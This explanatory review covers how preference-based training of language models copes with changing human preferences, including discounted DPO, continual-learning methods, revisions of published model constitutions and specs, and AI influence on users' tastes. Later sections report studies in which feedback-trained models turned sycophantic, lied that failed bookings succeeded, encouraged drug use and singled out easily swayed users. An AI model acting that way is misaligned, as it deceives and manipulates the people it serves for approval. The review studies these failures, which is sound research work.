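This method, which the researchers call non-stationary DPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss with one extra factor, a weight on each comparison. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step of age multiplies the weight by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

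They also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy's expected reward can fall short of the best possible under today's preferences. The theorem covers policies that weigh $d$ fixed features of an answer, which is much simpler than a full language model. It describes change by a *variation budget* $B_T$, the total distance that the true weights on those features travel over the whole period. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most of the order of

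$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4} \qquad\text{when}\qquad \gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{d\,T}}$$

The usual bound for a fixed target shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. When preferences change, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the same $B_T$. In one of the paper's simulations, eight weights make a smooth quarter-turn over 100 steps, which gives a $B_T$ of about 3.1 and a recommended $\gamma$ of 0.94.

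A developer can't calculate $\gamma$ this way, because it requires knowing in advance how much preferences will change. The guarantee also weakens if preferences keep moving at a steady rate, because $B_T$ then grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound gets looser as data accumulate. Discounting may still work well in that case, but the theorem no longer shows that it does.

In the simulation, discounting clearly beat ordinary DPO, and final accuracy was about the same for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9. A *sliding window*, which drops every comparison older than a set age, reached about the same accuracy but took more training steps. Son and colleagues suggest this is because the window discards old data that discounting can still use a little.

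They then trained Llama 2 7B on three datasets with artificial changes:

- **Opinions on global issues.** The preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked over 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- **General instructions.** One reward model labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. The gap between the two methods reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels.
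- **Risky requests.** The labels switched from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, either suddenly or gradually. With a gradual switch, the gap was over 10 points.

If the second reward model replaces the first at step 81 of 100, it supplies only 20% of the labels. Discounting older labels with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the new ones 65% of the weight, so the policy learns mostly from them even if every old label contradicts them. When preferences did not change, non-stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO, so discounting did no measurable harm in that test. Adding the time step to the prompt without discounting hardly helped.

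These results are less conclusive than they look. The accuracy figures measure how well the policy's built-in score ranked pairs of existing answers, not whether the policy wrote better ones. The researchers count accuracies above 50% as robust, but guessing would give 50%. For the risky requests, they also set $\gamma$ with a formula that uses the date of the switch, a date a developer would normally have to discover. The shift from American to German opinion is closer to a change of raters than to a change in the same people's preferences.

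Non-stationary DPO trains in a single pass over dated comparisons. A developer could use the same weights in every round, although Son and colleagues didn't test this.

### Protecting behaviour that nobody wants changed

Discounting labels by age can make a model worse at subjects that the new labels don't cover. Suppose the developer collected all its comparisons about poetry in the first of five rounds, and preferences about poetry haven't changed since. If weights are halved each round, those comparisons now have a sixteenth of their original weight. The model may then get worse at writing poems, much as Llama 2 did at rhyming.

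Methods for *continual preference learning* try to teach a model new preferences while holding its earlier behaviour in place. *COPR* (2024) does this by giving every set of preferences a fixed target. For each prompt $x$, people have ranked a small set of answers $\mathcal{Y}$. The target for stage $t$ is

$$P_t^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

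This target solves the standard RLHF problem, restricted to the ranked answers. Its normalizing sum has only a few terms, so a computer can calculate it. The scores come directly from the ranking and are evenly spaced, so in a pair the winner gets 0.5 and the loser −0.5. If the previous policy gave both answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the target is 73% for the winner and 27% for the loser, and training stops changing these probabilities once the policy reaches them. DPO has no such stopping point, so it widens the gap between the two answers every time a developer replays an old comparison.

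To preserve what the policy learned in earlier stages, the method stores 5% of the data from those stages. While the policy learns the new target, its KL divergence from each old target on the stored prompts must not rise above the level measured before the update. Training penalizes the policy for exceeding this limit, and the penalty grows for as long as the policy stays above it.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, then on summaries of Reddit posts, then on positive continuations of film reviews. They scored each task from 0 to 1 with a separate model.

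| Method | Average final score | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with 5% of old data replayed | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| COPR without the limits on old tasks | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| Retraining on all old and new data | 0.786 | – |

The limits clearly matter to the method, but it still forgot slightly more than DPO with replay, so its higher final average comes from learning each task better initially. Retraining on everything still worked best, but it took much more compute.

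*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) protects old behaviour by changing both the loss and the update. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability, under the policy's built-in score, that the recorded winner is preferred. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the policy on one pair.

| Probability given to the recorded winner | Push from DPO | Push from LifeAlign |
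|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Pairs that the model already gets right have almost no effect, so training on them again does little damage. Pairs that it gets confidently wrong have more effect than under DPO. This helps when people have reversed a preference, because the model is then confident of the old one, but it also gives mislabelled pairs more effect.

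After each stage, LifeAlign edits the change it has just made to the weights. It removes small components as probable noise, then halves the part of the change that lies in directions earlier stages have used. For example, if earlier updates all ran along one axis, a new update of 3 units along that axis and 4 units at right angles to it becomes 1.5 units along the axis and 4 at right angles.

Li and colleagues used LifeAlign to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets in turn, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The model's final average over three measures was 37.7, close to the 38.0 from training on all six datasets at once and well above the 32.2 from replaying old data alone. The advantage over replay was smaller for other models. When a language model graded the answers, LifeAlign scored 60.1 with Mistral 7B, compared with 59.4 for replay,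 and 60.8 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 57.3 for replay.

### Simulated change and switched datasets

Both papers describe their aim as following changing human preferences, but neither tests whether its method does this. Moving from dialogue to film reviews gives the model a new task, and what people want from a film review doesn't contradict what they wanted from a summary.

| Method | What changes during the test | Does the test reverse earlier preferences? |
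|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary DPO | The source of the labels, suddenly or gradually | Yes, by design |
| COPR | The task, twice | No |
| LifeAlign | The dataset, five times | Not deliberately |

When preferences reverse, these protections could hinder the update. Suppose COPR's stored examples include comparisons in which people chose long answers, and people now choose short ones. The limit on old tasks would then work against the change the developer wants. LifeAlign would have a similar problem, because its store also holds old labels and it halves every change along the axis of an earlier update, including a change that undoes that update. Both methods also need someone to decide which old preferences are out of date and remove them from the protected set.

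In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between a model that forgets a norm and one that faces two incompatible norms. They conclude that most methods address only forgetting, and they found no dedicated benchmark for conflicting norms.

None of these tests used labels that the same people gave at different dates. In a better test, a panel would judge the same comparisons every few months, along with new ones. Researchers would train on the early labels, update on the later ones, and measure both the preferences that had changed and the skills that should have stayed the same. The dated votes from Chatbot Arena are a poor substitute because in 2024 people's standards rose while their ranking of the models held steady, so a method that discounted old comparisons would have thrown away good data.

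### Rewriting the standard and relabelling

A developer who uses a written standard can avoid part of the trade-off between memory and adaptation. People's old choices record what they wanted at the time, but a language model that judges by a constitution can judge the same old answers again when the text changes. In the example with five batches, a developer who rewrites the principle on length and relabels everything has five batches of labels under the new standard instead of one.

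The developer has to relabel all the data the principle affects. If the developer changes the text and relabels only new answers, four batches still have labels based on the old principle, and the pooled estimate lags as before. The old answers also come from old policies, so the judge still needs to compare some current answers. Above all, the relabelled data can only be as accurate as the text. If 70% of people want concise answers but the new principle always requires them, the judge may choose the concise answer nearly 100% of the time.

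The constitutions and specifications that companies publish are a real case of revised standards. They show who makes the decision, and why.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), a main reason was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to situations they didn't cover. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (2026) describes a move away from a simple list of principles. The new constitution is far longer, at over 35,000 tokens.

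Anthropic had already changed its training before it announced the new constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the description in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, so a revision can change the labels directly. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers only Anthropic's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

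Anthropic decides what Claude's constitution contains. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company consulted outside experts and calls the constitution a living document. Anthropic said it rewrote the constitution to help the model generalise better, and did not cite a measured shift in what people want.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This reason again concerns the models' abilities, not a change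 in users' preferences.

OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers, as Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority was fundamentally the same and the strictest prohibitions were unchanged.

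Publishing a new standard doesn't retrain the model, so the model's behaviour differs from the published text until training incorporates the change. When OpenAI updated its model guidelines, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the update and said it was exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

The update also suggests a way to follow preferences without changing the model's weights. A new part of the Spec explains how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to judge what a person wants. If one user starts asking for shorter answers, the model can use that context to adapt to them without changing anyone else's answers. Retraining is needed only to change how the model behaves before it knows the user.

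In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) objects to a company making these decisions alone. Abiri argues that a private constitution can make the general rules clearer, but that people must still trust a company to make political choices for them. Abiri proposes that citizens help draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that the law then require developers to use it for every frontier model in that jurisdiction. Abiri presents this as a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers intend.

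Public drafting would change who decides, but it wouldn't by itself detect a change in preferences. A constitution that citizens wrote in 2026 could be as out of date by 2030 as one that a company wrote, unless the citizens also agreed when to reopen it. OpenAI has sought some wider input. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with over 1,000 users in connection with an earlier version, but as part of testing how well models followed the Spec. A single study like this can't detect a shift in preferences, which would require asking comparable groups of people the same questions at two dates.

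### Noise and organised pressure

A loop that adapts quickly to real change will also adapt quickly to chance variation in the labels. Suppose a developer tracks 50 topics, each with 20 new labels per round, and true support for concise answers is 30% on all of them. On any one topic, there is a 5% chance that at least half of the new labels will favour the concise answer, so on average two or three of the 50 topics will seem to have changed in each round. If the developer acts only when a topic shows this result in two successive rounds, a false alarm occurs about once in eight rounds, but the model also follows every real change one round later.

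Waiting works less well against an organised group, because its members can keep voting. Suppose each of the five batches has 1,000 honest labels, 30% of them for concise answers, and a campaign adds more votes for concise answers to the latest batch. The table shows how many votes the campaign needs to bring the estimate to 50%, and what the estimate is after four more honest batches.

| Weight given to the batches | Votes needed | Estimate four rounds later |
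|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2,000 | 43% |
| Halved for each round of age | 775 | 32% |
| Latest batch only | 400 | 30% |

When a training loop uses votes from many past rounds, a voting campaign has more difficulty steering the model, but the model also takes longer to recover afterwards. The slow recovery matters because the developer may not discover the campaign until later. If the developer does discover it, they can delete the campaign's votes, as long as they kept a record of who cast them.

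Better sampling helps more than any choice of weights. A campaign can flood a public rating button with votes, but it can't easily get its members onto a panel that the developer draws at random from its users. The developer can watch the public ratings for early signs of change, then check them by asking the same panel members to rate the same answers again, which helps separate real change from noise. Running a panel costs money, and the developer still controls how it is chosen.

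Chen and colleagues warn that continual training worsens problems such as changes in raters' judgments, because test data from earlier stages may be missing or no longer represent how people use the model. An easy precaution is to keep a fixed set of old comparisons for testing, even when the developer no longer trains on them.

### Which standards should change slowly

How quickly a model should adapt to feedback depends on what the feedback is about. Length, format and tone can change quickly because mistakes about them are minor, easy to reverse, and mostly affect the people who give the feedback.

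Limits on dangerous help shouldn't simply follow raters' preferences, because the people harmed by a mistake are often not the ones giving feedback, and some harms can't be undone. Anthropic's constitution includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons, and no amount of positive feedback should loosen them. Factual accuracy shouldn't follow preferences at all. If most raters come to prefer a false answer about vaccines, the model should still give the accurate one, because the evidence hasn't changed.

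One way to build in different speeds is to keep safety limits in parts of the model that later training can't alter, and to update preferences about helpfulness in small added modules. Chen and colleagues consider this promising but found no existing method that separates the two. Separating them fully would also be hard, since a request for medical advice can involve both safety and helpfulness.

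A standard that changes slowly prolongs any mistake in it. If Anthropic had made its early raters' preference for evasive replies a fixed safety rule, its models would have kept dodging questions. Such a standard should therefore be open to revision, but through a deliberate decision with stated reasons rather than the gradual effect of ratings.

Many disputes will be about which group a standard belongs to. In its October 2026 update, OpenAI retired much of the Spec's detailed style guidance, including sections that told models to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that those sections were never about style, and he would have given them more authority. An earlier version of the Spec favored discussing controversial subjects, on the grounds that refusing is also "a form of agenda". Ratings can show how many people agree with either choice, but not whether a majority should be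 able to change it by the next round. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have little independent guidance on writing these documents, so for now each company decides for itself which group a standard belongs to.

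## When the model changes the preferences it learns from

*Influence* is preference change that the model's own behaviour causes, whereas the changes discussed so far came from outside the training loop. If an influenced person had used a different model, or none, they would now choose differently between the same two answers.

Flattery appeals to preferences people already have, while influence changes those preferences. Suppose a writer enjoys praise, and a chatbot learns to praise every draft. The writer's ratings go up, but the writer wants the same things as before. If months of praise later lead the writer to reject honest criticism they used to welcome, the chatbot has influenced them. Ratings may rise in both cases. Having people judge old answers again would show whether their preferences had changed, but only a comparison with people who used a different model can show that the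 chatbot was the cause.

A model can also change preferences by giving good reasons, as when a chatbot explains how loans work and the person comes to prefer a cheaper loan. This fits the causal definition of influence, but few people would object to it, because the reasons would still seem good if the person knew how the chatbot had picked them. A chatbot can fail that test even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a chatbot that shows users only examples that fit their own guess. Even a perfectly rational user who takes the examples for a fair sample becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

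### Sensational news over 20 steps

Suppose a system chooses which news to show readers in each of 20 steps. Accurate news is always worth 1 per step to them. Sensational news is worth 0.6 per step at first, but ten steps of it shift the readers' tastes, after which it is worth 2 per step.

| Preferences used to judge | Accurate news | Sensational news |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each step | 20 | 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 2 = 26 |
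| Those held at the start | 20 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |

A system that maximises the total in the first row will show sensational news, although its readers would have rejected it at the start. Sensational news is still four points behind after ten steps, but draws level at step 14 and leads from step 15.

Whether to judge by the starting or the later preferences depends on whether the change is welcome, which can't be determined from the numbers alone. The same numbers could describe piano lessons that are dull for ten weeks and enjoyable afterwards, and most people would then judge by the later preferences.

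### Eight answers to the question of whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. In the ordinary version, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their *dynamic-reward* version, an action can also change the reward function. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$ (their preferences, beliefs and moods), and the system takes action $a_t$. The next pair of states then follows the probabilities

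$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

and $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives the step. The same step can have a different score for each $\theta$, so someone has to decide which score counts. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

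where $H$ is the number of steps and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise. The third column applies each notion to the news example, assuming that only sensational news changes tastes.

| Notion | Preferences that count | News it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Sensational | Rewards making people easier to please |
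| Final reward | Those held at the end, for every step | Sensational | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Accurate | Locks in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those people would have had without the system | Accurate | Can't improve on the natural course, and may still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each step, with influence forbidden | Accurate | May leave the system little to do |
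| Myopic | Those held now, for the next step only | Accurate | Misses delayed harm and limits ability |
| Privileged | One set that someone declares correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, with inaction as the minimum | Depends on what inaction means | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward favours sensational news even more strongly than real-time reward does, by 40 to 20, because it also applies the shifted tastes to the first ten steps.

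The researchers' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every possible set of preferences. It then discards a policy if another accepted policy scores higher under some preferences and no lower under any. If inaction means no news, worth 0, both kinds of news pass, and neither scores higher than the other under both sets of preferences. If inaction means that readers still get accurate news elsewhere, sensational news fails.

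Judging a system by a person's initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him in that life. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

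Collecting new feedback in every round doesn't avoid the choice, because it only moves the target from the initial preferences towards the current ones.

### Does training look far enough ahead?

The argument that a loop trained on users' approval will favour influence has four premises:

1. Training rewards the model for approval that users give at the time.
2. The model's answers can change users' tastes.
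3. Users with the changed tastes give more approval than before.
4. Training gives the earlier answers credit for the later approval.

Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple case in which a person's preferences can change only once and never change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it, the best policy over a long enough period is to influence the person's preferences.

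The fourth premise is the weakest for language models. Preference training usually scores one answer or a short exchange, but the news example needs at least 15 steps. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to train over as many as ten steps with simulated users. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with training over one or two steps.

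Short-sighted training protects only partly. An answer can change a reader's mind before the reader rates it, so training on a single step can still reward some kinds of influence. The approval signal can also help predict later behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, a heart that users can add to a message. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later.

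Retraining can also reinforce a shift in preferences that no one planned. A short-sighted system starts by showing accurate news, because the immediate reward is 1, compared with 0.6 for sensational news. But if users' tastes shift toward sensational news for some reason other than the system's choices, the next round's labels favour it, and the new model supplies it.

Optimizing over a longer period can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence users. Counting later clicks discourages clickbait, which wins a click now but loses trust later, and encourages the sensational news in the example, whose benefit comes only later.

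### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

Preference training can make a model more flattering without changing anyone's tastes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They start from the usual RLHF solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average over its corrections. Then

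$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When the KL penalty is strong, this depends on which group has the higher average score. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can determine the result.

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Corrections score higher on average (0.5 against 0.15), and with $\beta = 2$ agreement falls to 19%. But agreement rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 66% with $\beta = 0.5$.

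The reward model's scores come from people's comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those comparisons, agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections exactly when their average log-odds of beating a correction is positive. This average can be negative even if people prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, so corrections have the higher average score.

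Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Training against such a reward model therefore doesn't increase sycophancy on every question.

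Their proposed correction subtracts $\lambda = \beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ from the score of every agreeing answer when $\lambda$ is positive. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 1.03 and agreement returns to 20%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained policy, measured by KL divergence, that keeps agreement from increasing. The correction leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place, and they have not tested it in training. It also requires a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and the policy might learn to fool this detector.

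### User ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A thumbs-up button in a chatbot collects this kind of rating.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

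OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The episode is evidence of flattery, since users liked the model within days and the company withdrew it before any slow change in taste could appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but in the news example, sensational news scores highest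 on long-term satisfaction.

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user reactions better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Its tone was more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The model had learned what already earned hearts. The experiment did not measure whether users' tastes changed.

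Williams and colleagues found much worse behaviour when they trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users gave the latest version of the model a thumbs up or down, and the next version was trained on those ratings. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use in users who wanted encouragement and telling others that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details and behaved normally with everyone else. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

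Most of this is extreme flattery or deception. One scenario comes closer to influencing users' preferences. Its users were undecided about doing something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. But the researchers had set up these users to enjoy the result and rate the model more highly, a setup the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit users who are easy to sway, but it doesn't measure how many real users are like that.

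### Do users' tastes really move?

People often approve of flattery from the start. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Neither result shows a change in preferences, so longer trials are more informative about whether preferences change.

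*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants generally preferred friends and family to their chatbot for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic chatbot than with a neutral one. Each group was judging its own chatbot, so the sycophantic one may just have been more appealing. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although it spent as much time with other people. This is better evidence that participants' standards changed, because the question wasn't about the chatbot, but the effect is small and the analysis was exploratory.

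The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives stronger evidence. At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked to distant versions. The difference was 5.8 points out of 100, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the version made no detectable difference a month later.

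This result supports the second premise but complicates the third. People wanted more AI companionship even as they found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging with each conversation. Training on ratings would therefore have reinforced the behaviour less and less, while training on return visits might have reinforced it more.

Chatbots may also change people's choices mainly by informing them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or giving it away. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Even so, talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer.

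A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that users don't demand ever more flattery. But each decision followed a single conversation, so the experiment can't rule out slow changes in taste.

None of these trials had people judge the same set of answers before and after, so none directly measured whether the preferences that a training loop learns from had changed.

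### Belief lock-in

Small effects on individuals could add up across a population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define *lock-in* as a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, $N-1$ users and one language model estimate the same quantity. The model pools the users' opinions and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. If $\lambda_1$ is the model's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ is each user's trust in the model, the group is certain to settle on a false value when

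$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old opinions fade. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, so after ten trips old opinions have nearly seven times their original weight, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate.

The model's trust in each user may shrink as the number of users grows, so having millions of users does not necessarily make the condition easy to meet. If the model averages their opinions, $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$ and the factor equals $\lambda_2$, so lock-in requires users to trust the model more than they trust themselves.

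Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a year-long log of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new version. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. They also followed the most active users individually and found a decline, but it was not statistically significant on the main measure ($p = 0.07$).

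A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, which would change the ideas in their messages without changing their beliefs. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A company could find out more by giving a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves.
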